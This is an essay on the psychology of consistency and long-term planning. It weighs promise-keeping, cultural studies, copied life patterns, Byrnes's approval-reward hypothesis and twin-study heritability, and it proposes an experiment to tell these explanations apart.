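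People also keep promises when reputation isn't the obvious reason. Christoph Vanberg (2008) let people exchange promises before a game and then gave some of them a new partner. People were less likely to cooperate with a new partner than with the person they had made a promise to, even when the new partner had received a promise from someone else and expected just as much. This suggests that people care about keeping their own promises, not just about disappointing others. If people treat a plan as a promise to themselves, the same motive could keep them to it, although a promise to oneself is easier to cancel.

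Reward learning can explain much of the drive to be consistent, since people are quick to show annoyance at a broken promise. But their annoyance would teach someone to be consistent when others can see. It doesn't as easily explain why a woman would want to hold on to a secret ambition to write a novel, since dropping it would let nobody down.

### Other cultures, other kinds of consistency

If people learn from others to be consistent, they should be less consistent in cultures that value consistency less. Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman (1997) found that Canadians came to favour the CDs they had chosen over those they had rejected, while Japanese participants showed no clear sign of this. Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues (2004) found that Japanese students did show the effect when reminded of other people, for example by a poster with faces on it, while Americans showed it without a reminder.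 Etsuko Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005) found that Asian Canadians who identified strongly with their Asian background justified the meals they chose for a friend, but not the ones they chose for themselves.

These comparisons all predate Chen and Risen's objection. The statistical flaw they identified can't by itself produce a difference between two groups unless one group's ratings are less precise. If the differences are real, people in both cultures justify their choices, but culture affects which choices they feel they need to justify. That fits both an inborn tendency that culture directs and a habit that people learn from others.

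In 1999, Robert Cialdini, who helped devise the Preference for Consistency scale, and his colleagues asked American and Polish students how willing they would be to take part in a survey. Americans were influenced more by whether they had agreed to such requests before, and Poles more by whether their peers had, though both factors affected students in both countries.

The study most relevant to long-term decisions is by Tammy English and Serena Chen (2007). Asian Americans described themselves less consistently across relationships than European Americans did, for example as talkative with friends but quiet with parents. But within each relationship, their descriptions were about as stable over time as European Americans' were. So evidence that a culture cares little about consistency across situations doesn't show that its members abandon their plans.

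### Do people copy their plans?

One critic of the idea that people have a general ability to plan argued on a forum that what looks like long-term planning is a collection of separate patterns people pick up from others. A teenager near the end of school looks at universities because everyone does, or because the sort of person she wants to be would. She needn't have worked out how a degree would serve her long-term goals. The critic said the same of the woman who orders a cake a week ahead. She has learned that people order cakes in advance, whereas the critic, who likes cake just as much, had never thought of doing so.

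Learning the drive from other people would help with the problem that each person chooses too few careers to learn from experience. A trainee surgeon doesn't have to discover for herself that ten years of training are worthwhile, because other people tested that path before her. People who followed some patterns did better and gained status, and others copied them. Over many generations, the patterns that survived came to look like sensible plans.

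The view that people copy their plans from others is a reasonable account of how most people enter a profession, but I strongly doubt that it explains all planning. People also combine steps in ways they have never seen, for example when they have to get a sick parent, a dog and a piano to another city by Friday. A critic could reply that they are stringing together smaller patterns, but a person who can string together any patterns that lead to a goal has something very like a planner.

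Copying also doesn't explain why people feel bound by a plan once they have begun it. A teenager could decide on Monday to study medicine and on Saturday to join a band, copying someone each time. She will stick with a plan only if she also learns from people around her to finish what she starts, or if she wants to be someone who does.

### Approval reward

Steven Byrnes has proposed an inborn drive that could produce this wish. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he argues that the brain contains a circuit that rewards people when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and punishes them when that person seems displeased. He calls this approval reward. It resembles the friend's smile in CHAI's example, except that Byrnes thinks just imagining the friend's reaction also triggers a fainter reward. He suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day,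 often without noticing, and that the small reward they get from this is what we call pride.

This affects which of their own desires people identify with. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will come to see walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit. If they admire well-read people, it will be the other way round. Byrnes's explanation is that thinking about oneself is closely linked to thinking about how one appears to others, so the desires that feel good to think about having are mostly the ones that others would admire.

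In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes applies the idea to long-term plans. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in fifteen years has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from the reward of being one. Heavy discounting would also give such a distant reward little influence, as it does with late regret. Byrnes thinks her motivation is almost always immediate: the approval she gets, or imagines getting, for working towards her goal. Someone saving for a car likewise enjoys being a person who is saving for one.

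Approval reward could explain why drifting bothers people even when nobody is watching. The surgeon who thinks of giving up also imagines how this would look to others, and that thought is immediately unpleasant. This explanation combines the two sources, because people are born with the reward but learn from others what deserves approval.

But approval reward would make people steady only if the people they admire value steadiness. Byrnes says that it creates no particular force for preserving one's desires. If a person's friends are impressed by people who grow and change, she will want to change. Byrnes illustrates how flexible these judgements are with the joke "I'm open-minded, you're persuadable, he's a flip-flopper". So approval reward explains well why someone might value both commitment and the freedom to reconsider, but it is a poor basis for predicting which she will choose.

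Her audience may also change with the setting. At a rehearsal, the would-be surgeon's shards favoured a career in music by 3.6 points, so approval for keeping to her plan would have to be worth more than that to stop her from switching. But the people around her there are musicians, and she may imagine them admiring her for resigning from the hospital. Approval would keep her to her plan only if she cared more about absent people, such as her parents, or if the musicians also respected people who keep to their plans.

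### How could anyone test for approval reward?

Byrnes infers the circuit from behaviour and from what he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem could do, but he has not observed it. Other researchers have reached a similar idea from evolution. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride*, our ancestors depended on others to help them through bad times, so they had to weigh the direct benefits of an action against its effect on how much others valued them. Pride may be the brain's estimate of that effect. UC Santa Barbara's report on this research describes pride as universal among humans. A universal emotion could well be inborn, but its universality doesn't show that people everywhere take pride in the same things.

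Sociopaths offer one possible test. Byrnes thinks they have little or no approval reward, and notes that at least some seem to lack a firm sense of who they are. If he is right, they should care less than other people about living up to their past plans. But many sociopaths are also impulsive, so they might abandon plans for that reason instead.

Some people prefer criticism to praise, which is harder for Byrnes to explain. When psychologists let people choose whom to meet, those with a low opinion of themselves often chose someone who had judged them unfavourably. Recordings of people thinking aloud suggest that they were drawn to the praise at first, then grew wary of it because the critic seemed to know them better. Someone who wanted only approval would have chosen the admirer. Some people therefore seem to want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that is unpleasant.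 They might simply find accurate people easier to deal with, but their preference is still closer to a wish for consistency than anything a desire for approval alone would produce.

### Do genes settle the question?

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory leaves too little room for genes. He cited studies in which genetic differences accounted for part of the variation in people's political values (about 40%), religious values, vocational interests and willingness to wait for rewards. The home that siblings share usually matters much less, and for some traits, such as intelligence, the genetic share grows as people get older. Miller thought shard theory implied the opposite, because he took it to mean that genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shapes the rest.

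Pope replied that he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He and Turner deny only that genes can specify a value such as "keep to one career" directly in the brain. Genes can still affect the rewards a person feels and features of her learning process, such as its speed or the initial connections between neurons. Turner compared this with mathematical ability, which is partly heritable although evolution can hardly have built in algebra. Pope added that an artificial agent acts at random before training, and its behavior increasingly reflects its reward function as it learns. If people's reward circuits differ, their genes should likewise matter more with age. A commenter on Miller's essay pointed out that the inborn rewards themselves also change during development, for example at puberty.

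In Byrnes's account, people keep trying different ways of living, and even introverts go to parties now and then. People repeat whatever feels good, so over the years they settle into a life that suits their temperament. A woman who finds routine soothing might learn to be steady this way, and so might her twin raised elsewhere, although neither was born with a wish for consistency.

The reply seems to me to work only against the claim that heritability refutes shard theory; it gives no reason to believe the theory. We also can't learn from heritability whether the drive for consistency is inborn, because heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people in a particular population. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness, so the number of legs is barely heritable even though our genes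 are the reason we have two. Likewise, if everyone had the same inborn drive for consistency, its heritability could be close to zero.

The small effect of a shared home is a bigger problem for the idea that parents teach their children to be steady, because if they did, siblings should be more alike than we would expect from their genes. But children also learn from people outside the home. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. And if everyone in a country grows up admiring steadiness, twin studies within that country won't detect the influence of that ideal. Comparing twins' scores on the Preference for Consistency scale would be more informative than the figures for political values, but it would have the same limits.

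### Alone, abroad and in childhood

The explanations make different predictions about people whom nobody is watching, people in different cultures and young children:

| Explanation | Deciding alone | Across cultures | In childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn dislike of inconsistency | About as consistent as in public | Similar strength everywhere | Appears before children learn that others value it |
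| Reputation | Less consistent if nobody can find out | Stronger where others reward it | Grows as children learn what others expect |
| Copied plans | Steady on familiar paths, lost without a model | Follows local custom | Appears as children pick up each pattern |
| Approval reward | Fairly consistent, because people imagine an audience | Strong where admired people are steady | Pleasure in approval comes first, pride in steadiness later |

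An inborn dislike of inconsistency could still look different across cultures if people disagreed about what counts as inconsistent. Supporters of this view would have to say in advance which contradictions should bother everyone.

Approval reward and an inborn dislike of inconsistency are hard to tell apart by watching people who are alone, since both predict that people will mostly keep to their plans. Changing whom people admire would be more useful. Researchers could ask students to make a private plan, such as learning an instrument for a year, then introduce half of them to accomplished people who had dropped many projects and were proud of it, and the other half to equally accomplished people who had stuck to one. If approval reward keeps people to their plans, the first group should give up sooner and feel less bad about it. If inconsistency itself bothers people, the first group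 may still give up sooner, because they have heard good reasons to, but those who do should feel about as bad as those who give up in the second group.
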